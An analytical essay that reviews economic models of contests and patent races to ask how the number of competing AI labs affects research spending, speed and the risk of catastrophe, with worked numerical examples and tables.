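| 4 | 188 | 300 | 750 | 1,200 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 889 | about 2,935 |

People in groups of nine each spent about as much as people in pairs, so the total rose almost in proportion to the number of players. The nine together spent nearly three times what the prize was worth. Given what the others spent, a player in a group of nine would have earned the most by spending nothing.

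In larger groups, more people spent little or nothing, but others spent a great deal, and the two roughly cancelled out in the average. People in larger groups also learned less. When players changed their spending, they moved towards the more profitable choice 65 percent of the time in pairs but 49 percent in groups of nine, which is no better than chance.

Earlier experiments mostly found that people spend less when they have more opponents, as the theory predicts. Lim and colleagues suggest that the experimental design may explain why their results differed. In one earlier experiment, each person made decisions for six scenarios with different numbers of opponents, which could have led participants to think the number should matter. In another, participants competed in groups of different sizes over the session. An AI lab's rivals also come and go, so in this respect its situation is closer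 to the earlier experiments.

Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin found in 2017 that overspending shrinks considerably when people don't know how many rivals they face and might be alone. Other experiments found that people spend less when their budget is smaller than the prize. Even a rich lab's budget may be small compared with the value of AGI, so the extreme overspending seen in groups of nine may not occur in AI races.

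Labs could also overspend because they are overconfident. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, model contenders who overestimate how much their own effort affects the outcome. In their model, overconfidence always attracts more entrants and can push total spending above the value of the prize. Very overconfident contenders with few rivals put in less effort because they think they will win anyway, while mildly overconfident ones with many rivals put in more. Founders who believe that only they can build AGI well may be overconfident in this sense, though nobody has measured whether they are.

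In the experiments, total effort rose with the number of contenders, as the theory predicts, but even faster. The results fit less well with the predictions that each contender reduces its effort as others join and that rivals will stop before they spend as much as the prize is worth.

### Waste and danger

Economists consider spending on a contest wasteful when it affects only who gets the prize. Lobbying for a monopoly is the usual example. AI research is different because it also produces things people want, such as better medicines and software. In *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking*, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2007) distinguish contests over existing wealth from contests that create it. In the second kind, society also loses out if nobody competes, and they call this loss the lost treasure.

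In their model, contenders first decide whether to enter and then how much to spend, with a minimum outlay. If effort is effective enough, each enters only some of the time and expects to break even. Adding potential rivals then makes each one enter less often, and expected total spending can fall. As a share of the prize, it falls by as much as the chance that nobody enters rises. If that chance is 10 percent, expected spending is 90 percent of the prize's value and the expected loss from leaving the prize unclaimed is the other 10 percent, so together they equal its full value. This accounting assumes the prize is good for society. If nobody built a dangerous AGI, its absence would hardly be a loss in the same sense.

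Useful research doesn't necessarily make the rivals better off. Corchón allows the prize to grow with total effort. Suppose that each dollar of spending adds 50 cents to a prize that starts at 100, with α = 1. Two labs then spend 50 each, instead of the 25 they would spend on a fixed prize, and the prize grows to 150. After costs they have 50 between them, the same as with a fixed prize. With three labs, the total is 33.3 either way. The labs' extra spending equals the value it adds to the prize, so any net benefit must go to others, such as customers who pay less for AI than it is worth to them. Lagerlöf (2006), in *A Theory of Rent Seeking with Informational Foundations*, finds something similar for lobbying that gives a decision-maker useful information. Competition can benefit society, but the rivals may still spend more than is good for society.

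Whether the spending is wasteful and whether it is dangerous are separate questions. With α = 1 and a prize of 100, two labs spend 25 each (50 in total) and ten labs spend 9 each (90 in total). If the danger comes mainly from the largest single project, two labs are more dangerous despite spending less in total. If labs quickly learn from one another, so that total effort sets the pace for all of them, ten are more dangerous.

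If every lab devotes a fifth of its budget to safety, total safety spending rises from 10 with two labs to 18 with ten, while each lab's own safety spending falls from 5 to 1.8. The larger total helps if labs publish methods that all of them can use. It does little for testing that each lab must do on its own models, because each lab has about a third as much to spend with ten labs as with two.

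## How the number of firms changes research spending in patent races

A Tullock contest does not model when somebody wins. Economists who study patent races, in which firms compete to make an invention first, added time to their models, so these can show whether another rival brings the discovery forward. In the two best-known models, it does. Whether each firm spends more or less when a rival joins differs between the two, because they make different assumptions about when firms pay.

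### The shared set-up

Each of n firms chooses how much to spend, x. This determines its hazard rate h(x), the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. A firm working alone with a hazard rate of 2 per year would take six months on average to make the discovery. More spending raises the hazard rate, but beyond some point each extra dollar raises it by less.

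The firm that discovers first takes the prize V and the others get nothing. Firms discount future gains at rate r, so a later prize is worth less. Each firm's luck is independent of the others', which means that hazard rates add up. If a firm's rivals have a combined hazard rate of a, the average wait for the first discovery is 1/(a + h), and the prize is worth

V × h/(a + h + r)

to the firm before costs.

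### One payment at the start

In Loury (1979), *Market Structure And Innovation*, each firm pays x once, at the beginning, and keeps its hazard rate until somebody wins. (Loury's prize is a perpetual income, while V here is its total value on the day of discovery.) A firm raises its spending until the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar:

V × h′(x) × (a + r)/(a + h + r)² = 1,

where h′(x) is the increase in the hazard rate that one more dollar buys. With equal firms, a is (n − 1)h.

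If r is zero, the date no longer matters and the race is a Tullock contest. With h(x) = √x, for example, the decisiveness α is one half and each firm spends (n − 1)V/(2n²). As in the earlier Tullock examples, each firm spends less as rivals join.

A firm with no rivals spends just enough to get the prize reasonably soon, and it usually spends more once a first rival enters. With each further rival, every firm spends less, but total effort still rises, so the discovery comes sooner. Loury's proof requires that firms respond to a rival's extra spending by cutting their own only slightly.

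### Payments until someone wins

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation of Loury's model under the same title, changed the timing of the costs. Each firm now spends x per period and stops when anyone makes the discovery. They also allow a fixed cost at the start, which can be set to zero here. Expected profit is

π = (V × h − x)/(a + h + r),

and the condition for the best level of spending simplifies to

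1/h′(x) = V − π.

The left side is the cost per period of raising the hazard rate by one unit. The right side is the firm's gain from discovery, which is V minus π, the value of still being in the race. Another rival lowers π, which raises the gain from discovery, so each firm spends more per period.

A firm with many rivals can also spend at a higher rate because it expects the race to end soon, and so expects to pay only briefly.

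### The same example both ways

Take h(x) = √x, V = 10 and r = 0.1, with a year as the period.

| Firms | One payment: each spends | One payment: average wait | Continuing payments: each spends per year | Continuing payments: average wait | Continuing payments: average total per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 163 days | 11.3 | 54 days | 1.68 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 116 days | 16.1 | 30 days | 1.34 |
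| 5 | 0.79 | 82 days | 19.8 | 16 days | 0.89 |

A single firm would spend 0.53 in Loury's model and 0.82 a year in Lee and Wilde's.

The figures 1.25 and 11.3 have different units, since one is an amount and the other is an amount per year. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, warns that this makes it misleading to call the two results opposites. A firm can spend at a higher rate and still spend less in total if the race is shorter. With five firms instead of two, each spends at nearly twice the rate but for less than a third of the time, so its average total falls from 1.68 to 0.89.

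In this example, each firm therefore spends less in total in both models as rivals join, while all the firms together spend more. The models give different results for how hard each firm works during the race. For AI safety, that effort is probably more important than total spending, because a lab working at top speed has less time for testing, however little it ends up spending.

In both models, firms also spend more than would be best for them as a group, because each ignores how its spending reduces its rivals' chances. If the two firms in Loury's version chose their spending jointly, each would spend 0.22 instead of 1.25, and the discovery would take about 13 months instead of five. Dasgupta and Stiglitz, in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), likewise found that competition in research and development (R&D) can make research faster than is best for society.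 They added that firms may take too little risk, meaning uncertainty in the projects they choose rather than danger from the results.

Reinganum (1983) surveyed these models in *Practical Implications of Game Theoretic Models of R and D* and concluded that each had clear implications but that together they left considerable controversy. Later work has added reasons why the effect of the number of firms on research spending varies.

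### When extra firms shrink the prize

Both classic models keep the value of the prize, V, fixed as firms join. But if the same firms go on to sell competing products, adding firms usually lowers the profit from being ahead. In 1991, Delbono and Denicolò combined Lee and Wilde's race with a market in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and showed that total R&D could then rise or fall with the number of firms.

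In the example, suppose a third firm joins two that are making continuing payments for a prize of 10. If its presence cuts the prize below about 8.4, each firm spends less than before, which reverses Lee and Wilde's result. If the prize falls below about 5.6, the discovery also comes later. In *Innovation and product market concentration*, Delbono and Lambertini simulated a similar model and found cases in which total effort first rises and then falls as firms are added.

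The number of firms may also make no difference to research spending. In Sah and Stiglitz, *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, each firm can run several projects at once, and if several firms succeed, competition eliminates their profits. An extra project therefore earns money only if every other project fails, no matter who runs the others. Suppose each project costs 0.5 and has a 20 percent chance of success, and a successful project earns 10 if all the others fail. It is then worth running seven projects but not an eighth, whether two firms share the seven or seven firms run one each.

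Which of these cases applies to AI depends on what the prize is. A new lab that sells a cheap chatbot reduces everyone's profits from chatbots, but it has much less effect on the value of a lasting strategic advantage, which only one lab or country could have.

### Races in which a laggard gives up

In the classic models, a firm that has worked for three years is no closer to the discovery than one that has just started, so no firm can ever be ahead. Doraszelski (2003) explains that this follows from the assumption that discovery times have an exponential distribution, which is memoryless. The assumption makes the mathematics easy.

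In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), the hazard rate grows with experience. If research would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both carried on to the end, a head start of any size makes the second firm drop out at once. If both continued, the leader would be the first to reach the point where staying in was worthwhile whatever its rival did. The follower would then have to quit, so it has no reason to spend anything before that, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

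A follower stays in the race if it has some chance of taking the lead. For example, if research has two stages, the follower can take the lead by getting lucky in the first. Suppose again that V = 10 and r = 0.1. The first stage costs 3 a year and has a hazard rate of 0.5, and the second costs 2 a year and has a hazard rate of 1.

1. A firm alone in the second stage expects a profit of (10 − 2)/1.1 = 7.27. If a rival is there too, it expects (10 − 2)/2.1 = 3.81.
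2. While both firms are in the first stage, research brings each an expected 0.5 × 7.27 = 3.64 a year. This is more than the cost of 3, so both compete.
3. When one firm reaches the second stage, research is worth only 0.5 × 3.81 = 1.90 a year to the other, which quits.

The number of contenders falls from two to one halfway through, although nothing about the prize or the costs has changed.

Secrecy can also keep a follower in the race. If firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a follower might catch up before the leader reacts. As the delay approaches zero, a tiny lead is again enough to make the follower drop out. AI labs that hide their progress may therefore have more active rivals than they would if their progress were visible. All of this assumes that the prize is too small for two firms to race to the end and both expect a profit. With a larger prize, a small lead would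 not make followers drop out.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, study a race without luck and find that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. The outcome is less extreme in their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), which adds luck. The leader tries harder than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap closes. In a tug-of-war version in Vickers's thesis, the first firm to get a certain distance ahead wins. Both firms work hard when they are close, and both slow down markedly once one leads, though neither stops completely.

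In these models an extra firm matters mainly if it is close to the leader or could suddenly overtake it. Distance is equally important in the Armstrong model with public information, but the second team in that model affects how careful the leader is, rather than how much it spends as in the patent races.

### What happens in the laboratory

Field data on patent races rarely show what would have happened with one more firm, so economists have run experiments. Isaac and Reynolds (1988), in *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model*, had participants invest in research with a random outcome. Larger groups spent more in total but less per member, as in Loury's model, and typical behaviour was close to the Nash equilibrium. Lim and colleagues, by contrast, found that large groups spent far more than theory predicts.

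In a later experiment, *Schumpeterian competition in experimental markets* (Isaac and Reynolds, 1992), participants set prices and output and paid for research that reduced their costs. Markets with four sellers spent more on research in total than monopolies did. Comparing one seller with four gives little evidence about the effect of adding a fifth or a tenth, which is the kind of change that matters for AI now.

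Experiments on races with a leader and a follower have given mixed results. Zizzo tested the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and wide gaps did not lead to anything like a monopoly.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, got results closer to theory. Pairs of players raced to a fixed level of knowledge, choosing no effort, low effort or high effort in each round. If both made an effort, each also gained a point from the other's work. In theory, players who are level should both make a high effort, while a player two or more points behind should stop, which lets the leader slow down. Average effort was highest when players were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. But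 players also wasted money in races that began with a clear leader, where theory predicts no waste. People seem to keep competing for longer than they should, so a laggard in a real race may remain a contender past the point where it would quit in the models.

These races had two players each, so they test the effect of the gap and not the effect of n.

### Which costs AI labs have already paid

AI labs have both upfront and ongoing costs. A lab that builds a data centre commits most of the money before the first training run, and doesn't get it back if a rival wins. It pays for staff, electricity and rented computing power as it uses them. Which of the two models a cost fits depends on whether the lab would save the money if a rival won tomorrow.

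By this test, chips are only partly a one-time cost, because a losing lab could still rent them out or use them to serve customers. Research on a lab's own chips therefore also has a continuing cost, which is the revenue the chips could have earned instead.

Vickers sketches a model in which firms both buy equipment at the start and pay researchers until the discovery, but he finds no definite rule for how the number of firms affects either kind of spending. As an example, let K be the one-time spending on equipment and L the yearly spending on research, and let the hazard rate be (K × L)^(1/4), which is again √x if K and L both equal x. V and r are as before.

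| Labs | Equipment per lab | Research spending per lab per year | Hazard rate per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.51 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 1.90 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 2.02 | 0.96 |

When more labs compete, each lab buys less equipment but uses it more intensively, and the lab's speed hardly changes. The discovery comes sooner almost entirely because there are more labs.

That example assumes that all the labs know how many rivals they will have before they buy anything. When a new lab appears unexpectedly, the existing ones have already built their data centres and can change only what they have yet to spend. Lee and Wilde's model fits this case better, and it suggests that the existing labs would move more chips and people onto research. Loury's result applies when they place their next large hardware order, which might be smaller than it would have been without the new lab. But if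 a race lasts long enough for labs to replace their chips several times, even hardware starts to resemble a continuing cost.

Past spending also affects who gives up. In the models of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm that quits no longer pays any costs. A lab that quits after building a data centre saves only the running costs, so it has more reason than those firms to stay in the race when it falls behind.

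### Shared luck, repeated prizes and danger

The result that extra firms bring the discovery forward depends on their luck being independent. Vickers finds that fewer firms compete as their luck becomes more correlated. AI labs train similar models in similar ways, so a method that fails for one may well fail for all. A tenth lab would then shorten the wait by less than the patent-race models imply. If all the labs' luck were identical, the lab that made the most effort would always win, as in an all-pay auction.

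The classic models also have a single prize, while AI labs compete for customers and investors with each new generation of models. Vickers considers a series of patent races in which the result of one affects the next. One firm tends to become increasingly dominant if competition in the product market is intense, while firms tend to overtake one another if it is milder. The number of contenders in a later race may therefore depend on how profitable it was to come second in an earlier one.

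None of these models includes the possibility that the invention does harm. An earlier discovery is worth more to the winner because r discounts it less. In an AI race, an earlier discovery would also leave less time to learn how to make the system safe.

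## Whether danger grows with each lab or peaks at two

Three recent models of the race include a catastrophe that hurts every lab, whichever one causes it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that each added lab makes catastrophe more likely, and so does Gan. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the danger is greatest with two labs and falls as more join. Mattias Polborn also co-wrote the Bueno de Mesquita model, so he reached both results about a year apart. The models differ mainly in how much of the harm from its own haste each lab takes into account.

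### Dividing a fixed pool between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more firms raises both the industry's total speed and the risk of doom once a firm reaches AGI. A simpler model shows why. Each firm puts a share s of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of reaching AGI first is its share of the total speed, and if it wins, its AGI causes a disaster with probability s. A firm's payoff is V if it wins safely, 0 if another firm wins safely, and −L if there is a disaster.

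Suppose all n firms have chosen the same s, and one of them considers going 1 percent faster.

1. Its odds against each rival rise by 1 percent. For a firm whose chance of winning is 1/n, this adds (1/n) × (1 − 1/n) = (n − 1)/n² percentage points to that chance.
2. Each win that it takes from a rival is worth (1 − s)V. The cost of a disaster cancels out here, because the rival's AGI was just as likely to cause one.
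3. Its own lower safety does harm only if it wins, which happens 1/n of the time.

Both the gain and the harm shrink as firms join, but the harm shrinks faster. The ratio of the gain, (n − 1)/n², to the harm, 1/n, is (n − 1)/n, which rises from one half with two firms to five sixths with six. Each firm therefore moves resources from safety to speed.

The table uses V = L and a discount rate of 10 percent a year. It measures resources by the yearly rate at which they would produce AGI if they all went into speed, so 0.1 means an average wait of ten years and 1 means one year. Each entry is both the share of resources that goes into speed and the chance of disaster.

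| Firms | Pool of 1.2, divided equally | 0.1 for each firm | 1 for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 28.1% | 27.4% | 29.1% |

When six firms share the pool instead of two, the risk rises from 21.9 to 28.1 percent, and total speed rises in the same proportion, by 28 percent.

### Racing at an expected loss

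Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. In smaller markets, firms can expect to gain from AGI.

In the simple model, the critical size is 2 + V/L, which is three when V = L. Among firms that share a pool of 1.2, each expects to gain 0.17 of the prize from the arrival of AGI if there are two firms, to gain nothing if there are three, and to lose 0.16 if there are six. A worse disaster lowers the critical size. If L is ten times V, the critical size is only 2.1, so three firms already race at an expected loss.

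All six firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, but none can bring that about by leaving. If one left and the others carried on as before, it would still face a 28 percent chance of disaster and would give up its chance of the prize. It would expect to lose 0.28 by leaving and 0.16 by staying. Dziuda gave this reasoning for taking part in a race that one wishes were not happening.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this further. In its model of when to deploy AGI, the loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that decides the timing, so a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone. In the simple model, the loss cancels only in step 2. A firm's own precautions still affect how likely a disaster is if it wins, so a higher L makes every firm more careful, but not careful enough to offset the greater loss.

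Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that these incentives offer a new way to think about AI companies' calls for regulation. A firm that wants everyone to slow down, but would fall behind if it did so alone, has a selfish reason to want rules that bind its rivals too. That could explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions of dollars in the technology. This behavior isn't strong evidence that the industry has passed its critical size, though, because firms in a smaller industry would also benefit from slowing down together.

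### When more resources or a public lab helps

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk when the number of firms is below the critical size and raises it when the number is above. The last two columns of the table show that ten times the resources per firm lowers the risk from 23.9 to 21.4 percent with two firms, makes no difference with three, and raises it from 27.4 to 29.1 percent with six.

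The reason is similar to that in Lee and Wilde's patent race, where a firm compares winning now with the value of still being in the race. Below the critical size, being in the race has positive value, and extra resources increase it by bringing a probable gain closer. Firms then have less need to win at once and can choose more safety. Being in the race has negative value above the critical size, where richer rivals bring the expected loss closer and make each firm more anxious to at least win the prize.

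A limit on computing power could therefore reduce risk in a crowded industry and increase it in one with few firms. Dziuda suggests policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public lab can also help in some circumstances, even though it adds a competitor. UChicago Harris describes the idea as a government project that would put safety before speed, offer a safer route to AGI, and encourage private firms to be more careful. It says Switzerland is pursuing something similar.

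Suppose a government in the simple model sets up a lab with as many resources as the whole private pool of 1.2, and the lab puts only a tenth of them into speed. Its AGI would then have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster.

| | Two private firms | Six private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster without the public lab | 21.9% | 28.1% |
| Chance of disaster with it | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| Risk if a private firm wins against it | 23.5% | 27.9% |

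The overall risk falls in both cases, mainly because the public lab sometimes wins. The lab's effect on how the private firms behave is smaller and depends on how many there are. Six firms become slightly more careful, because the safer lab makes losing the race less frightening, while two firms hurry because it threatens a prize they had good reason to expect.

These benefits depend on the public lab staying cautious when it falls behind. If it copied the private firms' choices, it would be another well-funded competitor. A government that saw AGI as a contest with another country might find it hard to let its lab go slowly. The lab also makes AGI arrive sooner, after an average of 2.2 years instead of 3.0 in the six-firm case, because even a tenth of its large budget adds to total speed.

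### Gan's hurdle for one more month

Each lab in Gan's model has its own computing power instead of drawing on a shared pool, and chooses how much of it to put into capability research. Safety research is fixed at 5 percent. Gan defines the value of a month as the reduction in cumulative hazard H from one more month of delay. H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

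A lab slows down only if the value of a month is above a certain hurdle, which depends on four quantities besides the number of labs:

- r, the monthly discount rate
- V, the prize
- B, what each lab has if there is no catastrophe, whether it wins or loses
- κ, the sensitivity of the contest, defined so that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ

Suppose n equal labs are level, and one considers arriving slightly later. The amounts below are per month of delay.

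1. The delay reduces the hazard from the lab's own research by the value of a month, m. In Gan's main version, each lab carries 1/n of the industry's hazard, so the lab's expected payoff rises by a proportion m/n.
2. Later arrival costs it a proportion r in discounting.
3. Its chance of winning falls by κ(n − 1)/n², by the same reasoning as in the pool model. This costs V times that amount. The lab expected to have V/n + B, so the proportional loss is κ(n − 1)V/(n(V + nB)).
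4. The delay is worthwhile if m/n is greater than the sum of these two losses. Multiplying by n gives

m > nr + κ(n − 1)V/(V + nB).

The hurdle on the right side rises with n for two reasons. Each lab takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard it creates, which raises nr, and it has more rivals to take the prize from. Each new lab also adds its own B to the industry's total value, which makes the prize a smaller part of that total, but n − 1 grows fast enough to outweigh this.

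Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and V at 3B. With two labs, the hurdle is 0.5 + 7.5 × 3/5 = 5.0 percent a month.

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

A fifth lab raises the hurdle again but doesn't raise the risk, because four labs already put everything except their safety budgets into capability research. With a single lab, r is the only term left in the formula, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent.

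Gan's calibration is illustrative. It takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that three labs put half their computing power into research. The 75 percent for three labs is therefore an assumption, and the model shows how that figure changes with the number of labs. Other inputs matter as much as the number of labs. If the contest is half as sensitive to speed, the risk with three labs falls to 49 percent, below the original figure for two.

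The result also depends on safety research producing new knowledge, since otherwise even a single lab would have no safety reason to slow down.

Gan's second version keeps the hazard per lab fixed, at a third of what three labs would create together. The hurdle becomes

3r + 3κ(n − 1)V/(n(V + nB)).

With the same numbers, the hurdle is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Each lab now hurries most when there are three, and an extra lab can make the others slow down. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total risk still rises with each one added, because each lab is its own source of danger. With ten labs, the hurdle would be only 5.4 percent. But if each worked at about the pace that gives two labs a 53 percent risk in the main version, the total chance of catastrophe would be over 90 percent.

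Gan's main version also suggests that rivals are more likely to follow a lab that slows down when the race has few labs. If one of n equal labs slows down a little, its rivals slow down too if V/B is greater than n(n − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With V = 3B, a single rival would slow down too, two rivals would not react to a small change, and three would speed up.

### Why two can be the worst number

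In Polborn's model, each lab chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions give a lab a stronger product in a Tullock contest with decisiveness α. The technology causes a catastrophe beyond some unknown level of looseness, which is the same for every lab, so the loosest lab determines the risk for all of them. A lab's payoff is 0 if it survives without winning and −1 in a catastrophe, so V is now the prize as a fraction of the loss from catastrophe.

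A lab that is stricter than the loosest one lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore relaxes its restrictions to match the loosest lab, and in equilibrium all labs choose the same level of restriction, even if they value winning very differently. The most reckless lab, the one with the highest V, limits how safe that level can be because it has the most to gain from loosening its restrictions further.

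Polborn illustrates the opposite attitude with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. When Compton first heard that the bomb might set off an explosion of the ocean, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. His attitude corresponds to V = 0 in the model, but a lab whose V is even slightly above zero matches a reckless rival, because its caution would no longer prevent anything.

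The effect of n comes from what happens when all labs are level and one of them becomes 1 percent looser.

1. Its odds against each rival rise by α percent, which adds α(n − 1)/n² percentage points to its chance of winning. That is worth V times as much if there is no catastrophe.
2. Everyone's chance of survival falls by ε percent. If there is a catastrophe, the lab loses 1 + V/n, its survival and its expected share of the prize.
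3. The gain equals the loss when αV(n − 1)/n² = ε(1 + V/n).

The term (n − 1)/n² falls from 0.25 with two labs to 0.09 with ten, because a small advantage over many rivals is less likely to decide who wins. The loss from a catastrophe hardly changes, because "dead is dead", as Polborn puts it, however many others die. At V = 0.1, the loss falls only from 1.05 to 1.01. Extra labs therefore weaken the temptation much more than the deterrent.

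In Polborn's example, the chance of catastrophe, R, rises in proportion to looseness, so ε equals R/(1 − R). With two labs, α = 30, and V = 0.1, step 3 gives R/(1 − R) = 0.75/1.05, which makes R 41.7 percent.

| Labs | (n − 1)/n² | Risk by the formula | Risk when larger jumps are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 21.1% | 34.4% |

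The last column gives the lowest risk at which no lab gains from a change of any size. The formula considers only tiny changes, while Polborn's full condition for an equilibrium also rules out gains from large ones. Suppose ten labs are at the level where the risk is 21.1 percent. A lab that became 5 percent looser would raise the risk only to 22.1 percent, but its own chance of winning would rise from 10 to 32 percent, so it would gain from the change. By this measure, two is still the most dangerous number of labs, but ten labs are only about 7 percentage points safer than two, compared with 21 by the formula.

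All these figures describe the safest equilibrium. Every lab choosing the loosest possible level is also an equilibrium, whatever the number of labs, because no lab can reduce the risk by tightening its restrictions alone. Polborn follows an earlier argument that players will settle on the best equilibrium. That seems more plausible for two labs than for ten. If so, having more labs has a disadvantage that the table does not show.

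Decisiveness (α) matters more here than the number of labs (n). At α = 3, two labs run a 6.7 percent risk. At α = 30, they accept a 41.7 percent risk for a prize worth a tenth of what they could lose, though each would be much better off if it were certain to survive and lose the race. A lab with no rivals would take no risk, because it would win anyway.

### How hostility changes the worst number

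Polborn proves that the formula's risk is highest with two labs if V is at most 1, meaning that even the lab keenest to win values winning no more than it fears catastrophe. He considers this a mild assumption. At V = 1, a lab would be indifferent between surviving as a loser and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe, a gamble he thinks almost everyone would reject.

The assumption is less mild if a lab or a government dreads its rival's victory. In the Armstrong model, a team with enmity e gains e if it wins instead of a rival, and loses 1 − e if there is a disaster instead of a rival's safe victory. V is therefore e/(1 − e), which is more than 1 whenever e is above one half.

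At e = 0.75, the prize is three times the loss. With α = 1, the risk is then highest with three labs, at 25.0 percent, compared with 23.1 for two and 24.3 for four. At e = 1, losing is as bad as catastrophe, and every added lab increases the risk, from 33 percent with two to 40 with three and 47 with ten. A lab then has nothing to lose from a catastrophe except its chance of winning, and that chance shrinks as rivals join. Polborn's result therefore applies better to companies that would be disappointed to lose than to hostile states.

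### Why the models disagree

In all three models, a lab's gain from a small increase in speed or looseness contains the term (n − 1)/n², so an added rival reduces that gain. The race becomes more dangerous only if the harm the lab takes into account shrinks faster than the gain.

| Model | Whose safety counts | Share of the harm from its haste that a lab weighs | Each lab's haste as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
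| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | the winner's | 1/n, its chance of winning | rises |
| Gan, main version | every lab's | 1/n, its part of the industry's hazard | rises |
| Gan, fixed hazard per lab | every lab's | one third, for any n | rises to three labs, then falls |
| Polborn | the most reckless lab's | all of it | falls from two labs on, if V is at most 1 |

Gan tests how much the third column matters. If each of three labs counted all the hazard its own research created, instead of a third of it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent, even though the labs would still compete for the same prize.

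But counting the whole hazard is not enough to produce Polborn's result. In *Racing to Ruin*, too, only the leader's technology determines the hazard, but firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. In one of its examples, two firms with equal technology should stop by the time the hazard rate reaches β + γ/2, where β is how fast the prize grows with a firm's technology and γ is how strongly a technological lead raises its share. Extending that example to n firms changes the limit to β + γ(n − 1)/n. At β = 0.3 and γ = 1, the limit is 0.8 with two firms, 0.97 with three and 1.2 with ten. It rises because each firm has a smaller share of the profits when there are more firms, and so has less to lose. Polborn's labs have something to lose that doesn't shrink as the number of labs grows.

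In the simple pool model, the risk rises with the number of firms whether they divide a fixed pool of resources or each bring their own, but the total speed differs. Six firms with the resources of two are 28 percent faster than those two, while six firms that each bring as much as the first two had are several times faster.

Which assumptions fit AI best depends partly on what causes the danger. If all labs use similar methods that become unsafe beyond some level of capability, a second lab at the same level adds little risk, as in Polborn's model. If a lab's own mistakes can make its system fail, each lab is a separate source of danger. The best assumptions also depend on what the people in charge think they could lose. A founder who thinks a catastrophe would kill them faces the same loss however many rivals there are, while a company that considers only its shareholders' money is closer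 to the firms in *Racing to Ruin*.

The first rival makes a large difference in all the models. Going from one lab to two raises the risk from 6 to 53 percent in Gan's calibration, from 13.7 to 21.9 percent in the simple pool model, and from zero to 41.7 percent in Polborn's example. Going from nine labs to ten raises the risk by about 0.2 points in the pool model and lowers it by about 0.5 points in Polborn's example. In the main version of Gan's model, the tenth lab makes no difference, because the labs are already going as fast as they can. A tenth lab would change the others' behaviour very little in any of these examples, so its effect on safety would depend mostly on the accidents it might cause itself.

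## More independent decisions and more independent accidents

Besides causing accidents of its own, an added lab is one more group of people who could choose a dangerous step. Both effects make a disaster more likely even if no lab lowers its standards, and the same formula describes them. If each of n labs independently has a probability p of causing a disaster, the probability that at least one of them does is

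1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 10 percent, this is 41 percent for five labs and 65 percent for ten. The meaning of p depends on whether the disaster starts with a bad decision or an accident.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in rabbits, but only one had to think it was a good idea for the damage to happen.

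Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the group takes too many harmful steps, even if every member wants only the common good. For AI labs, the step could be publishing a dangerous method or training a system that might escape control. Their model works like this:

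1. Each actor estimates the value of the step. The estimate is the true value plus a random error that averages zero.
2. Each acts alone, and goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero.
3. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16 percent chance of mistaking the harmful step for a good one. This chance is p.
4. With four actors, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 50 percent.

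Although no actor in the model is biased, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. But the average estimate gets closer to the truth as the group grows.

One remedy is for the actors to share what they know before anyone acts. This may not be enough, because people often disagree even when they have the same facts. Sharing the information may also be the dangerous step itself.

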